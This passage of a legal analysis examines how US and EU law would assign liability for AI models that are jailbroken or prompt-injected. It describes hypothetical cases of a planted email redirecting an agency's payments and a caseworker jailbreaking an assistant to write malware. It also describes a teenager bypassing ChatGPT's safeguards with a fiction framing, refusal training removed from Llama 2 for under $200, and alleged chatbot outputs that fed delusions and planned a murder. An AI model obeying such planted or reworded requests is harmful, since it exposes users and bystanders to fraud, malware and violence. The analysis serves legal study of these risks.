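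Product liability and negligence overlap. Sharkey describes the risk-utility test as "negligence-inflected" because it also depends on whether a precaution was worth its cost. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3502* combines the two as well. It is a bill about product liability actions, but the first thing a claimant would have to prove is that the developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the product.

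They differ more over what counts as a failure. Ramakrishnan objects that product liability distinguishes products from procedures, and much of the protection against persuasion is procedural. A developer may ship a well-designed model and then leave a published jailbreak working for a month, or give a less restricted version to someone it has not vetted. Negligence law easily covers these lapses, but a product liability claimant would have to describe them as design flaws. He also lists open-source release, private access and internal use as gaps in the scope of product liability. For example, someone who uses a free downloaded model to harm a stranger may not have bought a product from anyone.

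Ramakrishnan's other main objection is that product liability gives special weight to consumers' interests, whereas negligence gives more weight to benefits to everyone else. In the filter example, suppose that some of the blocked requests came from programmers fixing flaws in widely used software, work that protects people who have never used the model. If the lost benefits were worth $1.5 million a year, the filter's total cost would rise from $2 million to $3.5 million, and leaving it out would be reasonable. A risk-utility test could include these benefits too, but only if the court considered people other than the product's users.

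Ramakrishnan acknowledges that negligence is hard to prove, because a claimant has to show what the developer did wrong and most of the evidence is inside the company. He therefore proposes a malfunction rule, borrowed from product liability. A claimant could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model behaved much as a person would in committing a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly failed to meet legitimate expectations of safe performance. He would also let claimants recover financial losses when a model's behavior is closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing.

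These proposals would help in case D, because a person who knowingly wrote malware for the caseworker would probably be committing a crime. They fit case C less well, because a clerk who believed a fraudulent email would be a victim of deception rather than a wrongdoer, so the agency might still be unable to recover its money. The agency could argue that the payment clearly fell short of legitimate expectations. That argument would let a jury decide the question of carelessness, but it would not remove the limit on recovering financial losses.

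Sharkey and Ramakrishnan disagree most sharply about how liability would affect what developers learn and disclose. Sharkey expects it to make developers investigate risks, while Ramakrishnan expects it to discourage them from investigating and disclosing, because what they find can become evidence against them. Sharkey's view is stronger for persuadability than for many other risks, because outsiders can attack a publicly available model and publish the results, so a developer gains less by not investigating. But some of the best evidence comes from tests that developers allow voluntarily, such as UK AISI's attacks on safeguards before release, and a developer that feared lawsuits could stop cooperating. Partly for this reason, Ramakrishnan wants government or independent experts empowered to check developers' work before harm occurs. Sharkey also favours combining lawsuits with review before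 release.

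## When someone else did the persuading: misuse, crime and shared fault

A claimant who proves that a model was defective may still lose some or all of her compensation if another person chose to cause the harm. Every jailbreak and prompt injection involves such a person. How far his conduct excuses the companies depends mainly on whether they should have foreseen it, but also on whom he harmed. He may have harmed himself, as OpenAI argues in Raine v. OpenAI, or a stranger, like the caseworker in case D who gets the benefits assistant to write malware. He may also have harmed the model's own user, like the outsider in case C whose email gets the assistant to send him money.

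### Four ways to shift the blame

A maker can argue that someone misused its product, but in most states this defense fails if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. A chair maker, for example, has to expect people to stand on chairs. A maker can also argue that someone created the danger by altering the product after the sale. That defense does not fit an ordinary jailbreak, because the user only types into the intended text box and leaves the model unchanged.

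A superseding cause is a later act so unexpected that the law treats it as the only legal cause of the harm. Deliberate crimes often qualify, but under the 1965 Restatement, a crime does not excuse the defendant if the risk of that crime is what made his conduct careless. For example, a burglary does not excuse a guard who left the vault open. Developers train models to refuse because they expect some users to ask for harmful things and to keep asking, so they can hardly call jailbreaks in general unforeseeable. They have a better argument about a jailbreak that took an expert several weeks, since a reasonable safeguard might not have stopped it.

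Comparative fault divides the loss among those responsible. In a 1991 California case, a jury held an attacker 75 percent responsible for a man's injuries, the bar where it happened 20 percent and the victim 5 percent. In California, each defendant is liable for all of a claimant's economic loss, but only for its own share of other harm, such as pain. If a jury in case D put 80 percent of the blame on the caseworker and 20 percent on the integrator, the stranger could still collect the full price of her computer from the integrator. Florida's Supreme Court refused in 1997 to let a negligent business reduce its share by blaming someone who committed a deliberate crime, although the legislature has since changed the rule for owners of premises. European law is also strict with makers when a third party contributes to the harm.

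### When the persuader is the injured person

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI had deliberately weakened the relevant safeguards. In 2022 ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before launching the model Adam used, OpenAI allegedly replaced this refusal with an instruction to stay in the conversation without encouraging self-harm. In February 2025 it allegedly removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. It alleges that the software never ended a conversation, even though ChatGPT routinely refuses requests for copyrighted text.

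OpenAI denies responsibility. In a court filing quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". OpenAI points out that its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm and bypassing its safety measures. It also says ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Storyboard18. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that he sometimes got past the safeguards by saying his questions were for a story, an idea he got from ChatGPT.

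The terms of use do little to show that Adam's conduct was unforeseeable. A company forbids bypassing a safeguard because it expects some users to try. California also generally lets minors cancel their contracts, and its courts do not let a manufacturer use contract terms to escape strict liability for physical injury. The 100 referrals help OpenAI more, because they suggest a safeguard was working and Adam kept going despite it. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as the dead person's own decision, and therefore as a superseding cause, unless the defendant's wrong left that person unable to resist the impulse.

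Whether "misuse" is the right word depends largely on whether Adam had to get around ChatGPT's safeguards. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", Carrier Management (2025) reports. If OpenAI had instructed the model to stay in such conversations, many of them involved no jailbreak, and "misuse" describes them poorly. The case would then be more about what OpenAI wanted the model to do than about how easily a user could talk it out of its rules. Adam may also have bypassed the safeguards in some conversations and had no need to in others.

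The court does not appear to have ruled on OpenAI's misuse defence. Raine is one of the coordinated San Francisco cases, which were still at an early stage in August 2026, when Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the claimants' lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the group behind four more suits filed in October expects them to join the same proceeding.

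A chatbot maker's defences can depend on who the claimant is, as the lawsuits over the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother, Suzanne Adams, show. Soelberg killed Adams and then himself after conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. Daily Journal (2026) reports that a California state suit concerns her death, a federal suit concerns his, and a federal judge refused in April 2026 to halt the federal suit in favour of the state one. In the federal suit, OpenAI can argue that Soelberg's own choices should reduce what his estate recovers. In the state suit, it can still blame Soelberg, but it has no comparable argument against Adams because she had no part in his conversations.

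### When the persuader harms a stranger

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, sued OpenAI in May 2026. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused student on timing, location and weapons. He has pleaded not guilty. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from many public sources and had not encouraged any harm.

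According to CyberScoop, Joshi's complaint alleges that the student's questions, taken together, gave reason to think he was planning an attack. Her case does not depend on a jailbreak. A model that assessed each question separately might have found nothing to refuse. This weakness is different from persuadability, although a filter that checked whole conversations could help with both.

In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. American law does not generally require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime. California's Supreme Court made an exception in 1976 for psychotherapists whose patients threaten an identifiable victim. Joshi wants something similar. PBS reports her argument that ChatGPT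 should have had guardrails to alert someone that police might need to investigate. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) lists the duty to identify likely misuse and badly motivated users among the core issues still open. Joshi's claim that ChatGPT was unsafe as a product does not depend on a new duty of this kind, because makers already owe bystanders a reasonably safe design.

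She must also prove causation. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that the gunman could have found everything with a basic internet search, and that a motivated criminal does not give up because a chatbot refuses. This argument is good for isolated facts, such as when a building is busy, but weaker when the model produces something tailored to the user's request. A November suit alleges that ChatGPT wrote a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" to murder her husband, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. In case D the argument would be weaker still if the caseworker could not program, because an internet search would not have given him working malware suited to his target.

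Expecting that some users will commit crimes is different from knowing that a particular user probably will. An anonymous woman's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) against OpenAI relies on this difference. It pleads negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to someone the defendant knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it. She alleges that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions and led him to harass her, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026). In April a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a further hearing in May, Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports. If the agency in case D had reported the caseworker's earlier attempts to get malware and the integrator had left his access unchanged,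 the stranger could make a similar claim.

Without such a warning, it may be easier to show that the misuse was foreseeable to the developer than to the integrator. The developer trained the model to refuse malware requests, so it plainly expected them. The integrator could argue that it never expected anyone to use a housing benefit tool for hacking, but it knew that the tool could write programs, and employees often misuse work equipment.

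Public authorities can avoid much of this argument. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly for making unfounded safety claims, and their complaints mention that some guardrails are easy to circumvent. A state that sues over misleading claims to the public may not need to show that those claims led to a particular crime.

### Stolen cars and converted pistols

Hyundai and Kia sold millions of cars in the United States without immobilisers, devices that stop an engine from starting without the right key. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurance research group, found that immobilisers were standard on 96 percent of other makers' 2015 models but on only 26 percent of Hyundai's and Kia's. Thefts rose sharply after videos on social media showed how to start the cars without a key. In 2023 the companies agreed to settle with owners for about $200 million.

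Cities also sued over the cost of the thefts and the reckless driving that followed. In November 2023 James Selna, a federal judge in California, largely refused to dismiss their claims. He did not decide whether the cities' allegations were true, but accepted that, if they were, the crimes were a foreseeable result of leaving out a standard anti-theft device. The federal road safety regulator took a different view that year and declined to seek a recall, partly because the matter involved intentional crime.

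The thefts resemble both cases at the benefits agency. The car owners were in the agency's position in case C, because a criminal exploited a weakness in the product to harm its user. The cities were closer to the stranger in case D. The videos were much like a published jailbreak, since anyone could copy the trick and the product's design stayed the same.

An immobiliser, however, costs little, barely inconveniences honest drivers and would have stopped the trick in the videos. A better classifier blocks some legitimate requests and still fails sometimes. The cars are therefore a good analogy for a model that lacks a safeguard most of its rivals have, or for an assistant with no check on payments, but a poor one for a well-defended model that somebody eventually broke.

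The pistol cases depend on a 2005 federal law that protects gun makers from most suits over criminal misuse of their products. The law allows some claims for defective design, but if someone fired the gun in a deliberate crime, it treats the crime as the sole legal cause. Criminals can convert many Glock pistols to automatic fire with a small illegal device, and Chicago sued Glock in 2024, arguing that the company had long known this and could have made conversion harder. The city relied on the law's exception for companies that knowingly break laws on selling or marketing guns, and in 2025 a Cook County judge let the suit proceed.

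The Supreme Court applied the same exception narrowly in June 2025 and unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against American gun makers. Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the makers aided illegal sales, even if they knew that some dealers were making them. A claimant who accused a developer of aiding a user's crime would face a similar difficulty, because knowing that some users will jailbreak a model does not amount to helping them. A design defect or negligence claim does not require proof that the developer helped the user.

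| | Car without immobiliser | Convertible pistol | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the wrongdoer does | Starts the car with a copied trick | Adds an illegal part | Rewords a request | Rewords a request or retrains the model |
| What the maker can do after release | Offer a repair to each owner | Mostly change future pistols | Update safeguards for everyone, or close an account | Mostly change future versions |
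| Does a federal law shield the maker from suits over crime? | No | Yes, with exceptions | No comparable law | No comparable law |

Congress evidently thought that gun makers needed a statute to make the criminal solely responsible. It has passed no comparable statute for AI developers, so a developer in case D would have to rely on the ordinary foreseeability rules. The developer could also raise other defences, such as free speech. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Joshi told the court in October that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct.

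### When the persuader attacks the user

In case C, the agency bought the assistant to read email from the public, and nobody there misuses it. The fraudster has not agreed to any terms of use that the integrator could cite. Anyone who sells an assistant for this purpose should expect fraudulent email, so the integrator is unlikely to persuade a court that the fraud was a superseding cause.

The integrator's remaining argument is that the agency should have protected itself. If the integrator had supplied a telephone check and the agency had switched it off to save time, a jury might reasonably put most of the loss on the agency, but the agency's share should be small if the integrator had advertised the assistant as safe without one. Because the loss is purely financial, however, the agency will probably have to sue under its contract, where courts do not usually divide damages according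 to fault.

The agency would also struggle to pass the loss to its bank. Under American commercial law, a bank that follows a commercially reasonable security procedure agreed with its customer can usually treat the resulting payment order as the customer's own. The assistant sent this order with the agency's genuine credentials.

### AB 316 and the draft SAFE AI Act

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that its conduct did not cause the injury or that others share responsibility, as Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* explains.

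The law therefore changes little when someone has persuaded the model. In case C, the integrator could not argue that the assistant chose to pay, but it could argue that a fraudster deceived the assistant, which is a better defense. AB 316 matters more when nobody persuaded the model, for example if the assistant deletes difficult claims to clear a backlog. Defendants in such cases can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, though Independent Tribune notes that this may become harder if AI agents hack other companies more often. Published jailbreaks should likewise make it harder for developers to argue that they could not have expected the next one.

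The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). "Unintended" is ambiguous after a jailbreak. In case D the caseworker intended the malware and the developer did not. If only the developer's intention counts, the stranger, who is clearly a third party, would have a claim. If the user's intention counts too, the rule would cover only actions that nobody requested. In case C neither the developer nor the agency intended the payment, but the agency is a customer and may not qualify as a third party. In early December 2026 the draft had only one Republican backer.

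### Models with the safeguards removed

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it. Gade, Lermen and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* (2023) that they had removed the refusal training from one version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Someone with a copy retrained this way does not need to persuade it.

A developer has a serious defence if someone else altered its model. In Robinson v. Reed-Prentice, an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and the machine injured a worker's hand. New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer in 1980, holding that a maker is not responsible when someone else destroys a key safety feature, even if the maker could have foreseen it. Under that rule, a developer would probably not be liable for a design defect if a criminal used a copy of its model with the safeguards removed. But many other states hold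 makers responsible for foreseeable alterations. A developer that publishes weights could hardly say it did not expect retraining, because customisation is a main reason people download models.

New York later allowed a claim over a forklift whose maker had designed its overhead guard to come off. A claimant could compare that guard to refusal training that can be removed for $200. The comparison is imperfect because the forklift's maker could have fixed the guard in place, whereas developers have had difficulty making refusals survive retraining. For some dangers, developers may be able to filter the training data instead. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of a model's training data, and the model then resisted extensive retraining on that subject. Such filtering might count as a reasonable alternative design in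 a case about a pathogen, but it would be much less practical for malware, which relies on the same programming knowledge as legitimate software.

New York's courts also sometimes require a maker to warn users about the danger of removing a guard. Such a warning would not help the stranger in case D if the caseworker had used a stripped model, because the caseworker would have wanted the safeguards gone. A licence that prohibited their removal would help little either, since the stranger is not a party to it. *AI Terms of Use* (2025) also raises the question of whether a company can restrict the use of something it does not own.

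The person who removed the safeguards is often the more obvious defendant, especially if he published the stripped model for others to use. AB 316 would stop him from blaming the model, because it applies to anyone who modified an AI system. If he published it anonymously, the stranger may be able to sue only the caseworker and the original developer.

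## Defectiveness and cybersecurity duties in European law

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers software, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and its introduction names AI systems as an example. The stranger in case D would therefore not have to argue that a model is a product. The maker of a defective product is liable even if it took every reasonable care. The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act are also relevant to persuadability because they set requirements that some products must meet before sale, and breaking one can help an injured person prove a defect.

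### Which countries are ready

The directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date from 9 December in the original text. An assistant sold in November 2026 therefore remains under the old rules, which did not mention software. A later update can bring it under the new rules, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as newly supplied. Replacing the assistant's underlying model could count as such a modification if it created new risks.

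Member states must write a directive into their own laws, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that by about August only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and the law firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a statement from the governing coalition. In Austria, a consultation on the draft ended on 12 November, but Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that parliament still had no government bill on 4 December.

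In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. Courts there must interpret existing national law to match the directive as far as they can, and the injured person may have a claim against the state for the delay.

### The safety people are entitled to expect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or "that a person is entitled to expect". This resembles the consumer expectations test in California and Florida, but the court asks what the public at large is entitled to expect, regardless of what the particular user believed. The claimant does not have to propose a better design.

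The court considers all the circumstances, including how the maker presented the product and any safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so announcing that every model can be jailbroken gives a developer little protection. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, but a claimant could use a gap as wide as the one CAISI found between DeepSeek's R1-0528 and American models as evidence of what the public may expect. The directive's list of circumstances does not mention the legitimate requests that a stricter filter would block, but the list is not exhaustive, and developers will want courts to consider those requests.

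For a product whose purpose is to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, the court also considers any failure to fulfil that purpose. A classifier sold separately to stop jailbreaks is a similar product, so a missed jailbreak might count more heavily against the classifier's maker than against the developer of the model it was meant to protect.

Another circumstance is the product's reasonably foreseeable use. The directive's recitals, introductory paragraphs that explain the law but are not binding, extend this to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". Their examples are misuse by children and by a machine operator who loses concentration. A teenager who tells a chatbot that his questions are for a story, as Adam Raine reportedly did, fits this description fairly well. Case C is simpler because the agency used the assistant to read email, as the integrator intended.

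Case D is harder. Recital 46, in discussing presumptions of defect, says that foreseeable use could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A caseworker's attempt to get malware is predictable but unlawful. If courts apply the same description when deciding what counts as a defect, a developer could argue that nobody is entitled to expect a product to be safe in a criminal's hands. The stranger could reply that foreseeable use is only one circumstance among many, and that the developer presented its model as refusing such requests.

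### Updates and the maker's control

American law usually judges a design as it was when the maker sold it. If the maker keeps control of a product after the sale, the directive judges the product as it was when that control ended. A maker has control for as long as it can supply updates. A developer that hosts a model can change it at any time, so it controls the model throughout the model's working life.

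Suppose a developer releases a model in January, somebody publishes a jailbreak in March, and the caseworker copies it in May. The developer cannot escape liability by showing that the model was safe enough in January. The directive does not oblige the developer to supply updates, but if the lack of an update leaves the model defective, the developer has to pay for the resulting damage.

Downloaded models are different because the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot install it on other people's computers. Recital 51 protects a maker whose customer fails to install a safety update, but offers less protection to a developer that could have published a correction and did not.

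### Proving the defect

The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Several rules make this easier:

- If her claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker fails to do so.
- The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use.
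- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complex technology. Under the same recital, a claimant need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show that proof is too difficult. According to Reed Smith, draft laws in Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive.

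Disclosure is probably the most useful of these rules in a persuasion case, because a developer's test records would show how easily its staff broke the model before release and what they did about it. The presumption for complex cases may help less, because persuasion is easier to demonstrate than many AI failures. The conversation shows what the user typed, and an expert can try it again. How much resistance to persuasion the public is entitled to expect remains uncertain, and a court has to judge this however well it understands the technology.

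### Knowing about a defect and being able to cure it

Under the development risk defence, a maker can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under the maker's control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the maker itself knew.

Researchers have documented persuadability so thoroughly that a developer cannot call it undiscoverable. If the defect is weak resistance to reworded requests, testers could have discovered it without predicting the exact words the caseworker used. The developer would have a stronger argument if the attack were of an entirely new kind that no existing test resembled.

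The lack of a complete remedy also does not help the developer, because the defence concerns whether anyone could discover the defect, and a well-known defect may still be impossible to fix. The lack of a remedy matters earlier, when the court decides what safety the public may expect. If no developer can build a model that resists everyone who tries to persuade it, the public is probably not entitled to expect one.

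Countries can depart from this defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

### Does persuasion count as exploitation?

Under Article 13, a court may not reduce a maker's liability because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of "a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability". In case C, the system's susceptibility to the fraudster's email would usually meet the definition of a vulnerability in the Cyber Resilience Act, which the same legislators adopted on the same day, so a court could reasonably treat the email as exploitation. It is less certain that the caseworker's jailbreak would count, because jailbreaks are hard to classify in general.

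The court may not need to decide whether persuasion counts as exploitation, however, because Article 13 covers any "act or omission of a third party" and the recital offers exploitation only as an example. Persuading a model is an act, and the caseworker fits the recital's description of a third party as someone other than a potentially liable business, even though he is also the product's user.

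The rest of the recital is less favourable to claimants. It applies only where the product is already defective, for example because a vulnerability makes it less safe than the public may expect. A successful attack is therefore not enough to establish a defect. If the caseworker needed several weeks to break a well-defended model, a court could find that the model was as safe as the public may expect, and the stranger would get no compensation from its maker.

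If the model was defective, the maker owes the stranger full compensation for the losses the directive covers. Unlike in California, the integrator's share of the blame would not limit what it owed her for any of these losses, although it could try to recover money from the caseworker under national law. The maker's liability can be reduced only if the stranger, or someone she is responsible for, was also at fault. Terms of use cannot limit it because the directive prohibits contractual exclusions.

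### Who can claim, and for what

The directive compensates only natural persons, and only for certain kinds of damage. This excludes most of the losses in case C.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's money (case C) | No | The agency is not a natural person, and the loss is purely financial |
| A tenant's late rent (case C) | No | The loss is purely financial |
| The stranger's computer, which she also uses for work (case D) | Yes | The directive excludes only property used exclusively for professional purposes |
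| Her family photographs | Yes, unless she can restore them at no cost | She does not use this data professionally |
| Her clients' files | No | The directive excludes data used for professional purposes, even if she also uses it privately |
| A leak of her personal data | No | She would need a claim under data protection law |

A planted email can still lead to a valid claim if the product controls something physical. If a home assistant read a planted email and turned off the heating in January, and the pipes burst, the householder could claim for the damage to the house. In case C, the agency would have to rely on its contract or on other national liability rules, which the directive leaves in place.

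The stranger has a claim worth bringing even if her computer was cheap. The old directive excluded the first 500 euros of property damage, but as Januschewsky notes, that threshold is being removed. She can sue the integrator as the manufacturer of the assistant, and also the developer if the model was a defective component that made the assistant defective. The new directive should apply even though the integrator built the assistant for one agency, because it also covers products that go straight into commercial use without being offered on the market.

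The developer could argue that the fault lay in the assistant's design, since the integrator should have blocked program code. The directive exempts a component maker that proves this. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg argue that a model's output results jointly from the developer's work and the customer's changes. They think developers should generally not be responsible for risks that arise only from the customer's use of the model, unless, for example, they gave inadequate warnings. To investigate such disputes, they propose that an expert test whether the problem also appears in the original model, if someone has kept a copy.

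In case D, the expert could give the caseworker's prompts to the model without the integrator's instructions. A refusal would suggest that the integrator's changes had weakened the model. If the model wrote the malware, its own refusals had failed too, but the integrator could still have prevented the harm. The test therefore identifies the developer's contribution better than the integrator's, because testing the original model cannot reveal a restriction that the integrator failed to add.

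A company that removes a model's safeguards and then sells the modified model can become its manufacturer under the directive. A hobbyist who gives such a model away is harder to hold liable, because the directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A business that publishes weights without charge may still be acting commercially, in which case this exemption would not apply.

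### Known exploitable vulnerabilities

The liability directive applies after someone is hurt, whereas the European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) controls what manufacturers may sell. As adopted, the act's product requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements* (2025) reproduces the annex that lists them. One requires manufacturers to supply products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities".

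If an assistant's openness to planted text is a vulnerability, it is a known one that nobody can remove completely, so a literal reading of the requirement would keep nearly every such assistant off the European market. The annex gives authorities good reasons to avoid that result. The requirement applies "where applicable" and on the basis of the maker's risk assessment, and the general duty is to provide "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". The Act also calls a vulnerability exploitable only if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operating conditions.

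These conditions include the checks around the model. Suppose separate software stops the assistant from paying a new account until a caseworker has telephoned the claimant. The fraudster in case C may still mislead the model but cannot obtain the money, so the weakness is no longer exploitable for that fraud. Without the check, the integrator would be selling a payment system with a weakness that it knew about and that any fraudster could exploit. The ban would work well in this case because it would make the integrator redesign the assistant without requiring it to fix the model.

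Authorities might instead apply the ban to particular attacks and require makers to block each published jailbreak or planted text. They could check compliance easily but would learn little about the underlying weakness. GLM-5.2, for example, resisted every published hijacking attack that CAISI tried but was weaker against tailored ones. The annex also requires makers to limit the ways an attacker can reach a product and to reduce the impact of incidents, and these requirements fit persuadability better than the ban on known flaws does. A maker can meet them by giving an assistant fewer powers, even if the model remains just as persuadable.

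It is less certain that the Act covers hosted models. Its definition of a product, which Springlex's *Annex I Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2024) reproduces, includes "remote data processing solutions". If a developer sells a phone app that depends on a model hosted on the developer's own servers, the model is probably part of the product. If people use the same model only through a website, it is more likely to be a service outside the Act.

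The integrator's assistant falls between these examples. Even if the rented model is not part of the integrator's product, the integrator must assess the risks of connecting its own software to an outside model that may act on a stranger's email. The Act could therefore impose duties on the integrator and none on a developer that only rents out access. The liability directive avoids this gap because it expressly covers hosted software.

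Once the Act's requirements apply, a breach of one could give the stranger in case D a presumption of defect, but only if the requirement was meant to prevent her kind of damage. She could cite an item in the annex about reducing a product's negative effects on other devices and networks. The connection is weak, however, because the item concerns the availability of services those devices and networks provide, and because the program that wrecked her computer was the caseworker's malware, not the assistant.

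### How the AI Act divides persuasion

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their uses and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it applies to providers that supply the Union market, wherever they are based. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) and AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, set out the new dates.

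| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| New bans on systems that produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products that other safety laws regulate | 2 August 2028 |

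Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. The attacks it lists include poisoned training data, as in case A, and inputs designed to make a model err, a description that fits the email in case C. Case D fits poorly because the caseworker, who has a valid login, is hard to describe as an unauthorised third party. The article requires measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, but it does not set a maximum success rate for attacks.

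Whether the benefits assistant is high-risk under the Act depends on what it does. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits or to grant and withdraw them. An assistant that approves claims would normally qualify. If it only updated bank details and made payments that caseworkers had already approved, the integrator could argue that it fell outside the list, although a fraudster could steal just as much.

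The rules for general-purpose models classify persuasion differently. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act says pose "systemic risk", must test them against attacks, reduce serious risks and protect the models themselves. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The code lists resistance to jailbreaks among its safety measures, which must withstand adversarial pressure, while its security measures cover unauthorised access to a model and theft of its weights. The code is mainly about large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks, so an incident in which malware wrecked one computer would probably not amount to a breach.

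By this classification, a jailbreak is a safety failure and a stolen model is a security failure. A developer could use the distinction to argue that jailbreaks fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, which deals with cybersecurity. But the same argument would weaken its position under the liability directive, under which a product is defective if it lacks safety.

### A ban that mentions circumvention

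The ban in the newest part of the AI Act comes closest to a legal standard for persuadability, though only for sexual images and similar material. According to Recital 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban covers systems intended to produce non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. It also covers systems built for other purposes if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

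Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The assessment covers foreseeable ways of getting around them "without significant technical modification". A user who rewords a request has made no technical modification, so the provider must prepare for jailbreaks. Retraining a downloaded model to remove its refusals is probably a significant modification. When someone reports a way around the safeguards, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures, and what is reasonable depends partly on how it released the model.

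Under this standard, a provider does not break the law just because one user succeeded once, but it cannot ignore a bypass it knows about. Supervisors must decide how much reduction is sufficient, as the recital gives no figure. Legislators could write a similar rule for malware, but it would be much harder to apply. A provider can block non-consensual sexual images of real people with little effect on legitimate users, whereas a filter strict enough to stop most malware would also obstruct programmers who repair security flaws.

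## What security certificates test: Common Criteria and FedRAMP

European law requires "appropriate" cybersecurity but gives no figure for how much resistance is enough. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, provides a scale. An independent laboratory attacks the product and scores how hard it was to break. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, checks a provider's security controls and how quickly it deals with weaknesses. Either scheme could in principle cover persuadability, but neither appears to have required a test of it.

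### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

The vendor first chooses the target of evaluation, which can be a whole product or part of one. It then writes a security target, which lists the threats the product faces, the security functions that counter them, and the vendor's assumptions about where customers will use it. Industry groups and governments write protection profiles for common types of product, such as firewalls and passport chips. These profiles set the same claims for every vendor so that buyers can compare certificates.

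Seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, describe how thoroughly the laboratory checks the claims. According to TrustAtlas' *Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408)*, most commercial products fall between EAL2 and EAL4. A higher level means closer scrutiny of the same claims. If the benefits assistant's security target covered only logins and encryption, the agency could not tell even from an EAL7 certificate whether a stranger's email could redirect a payment.

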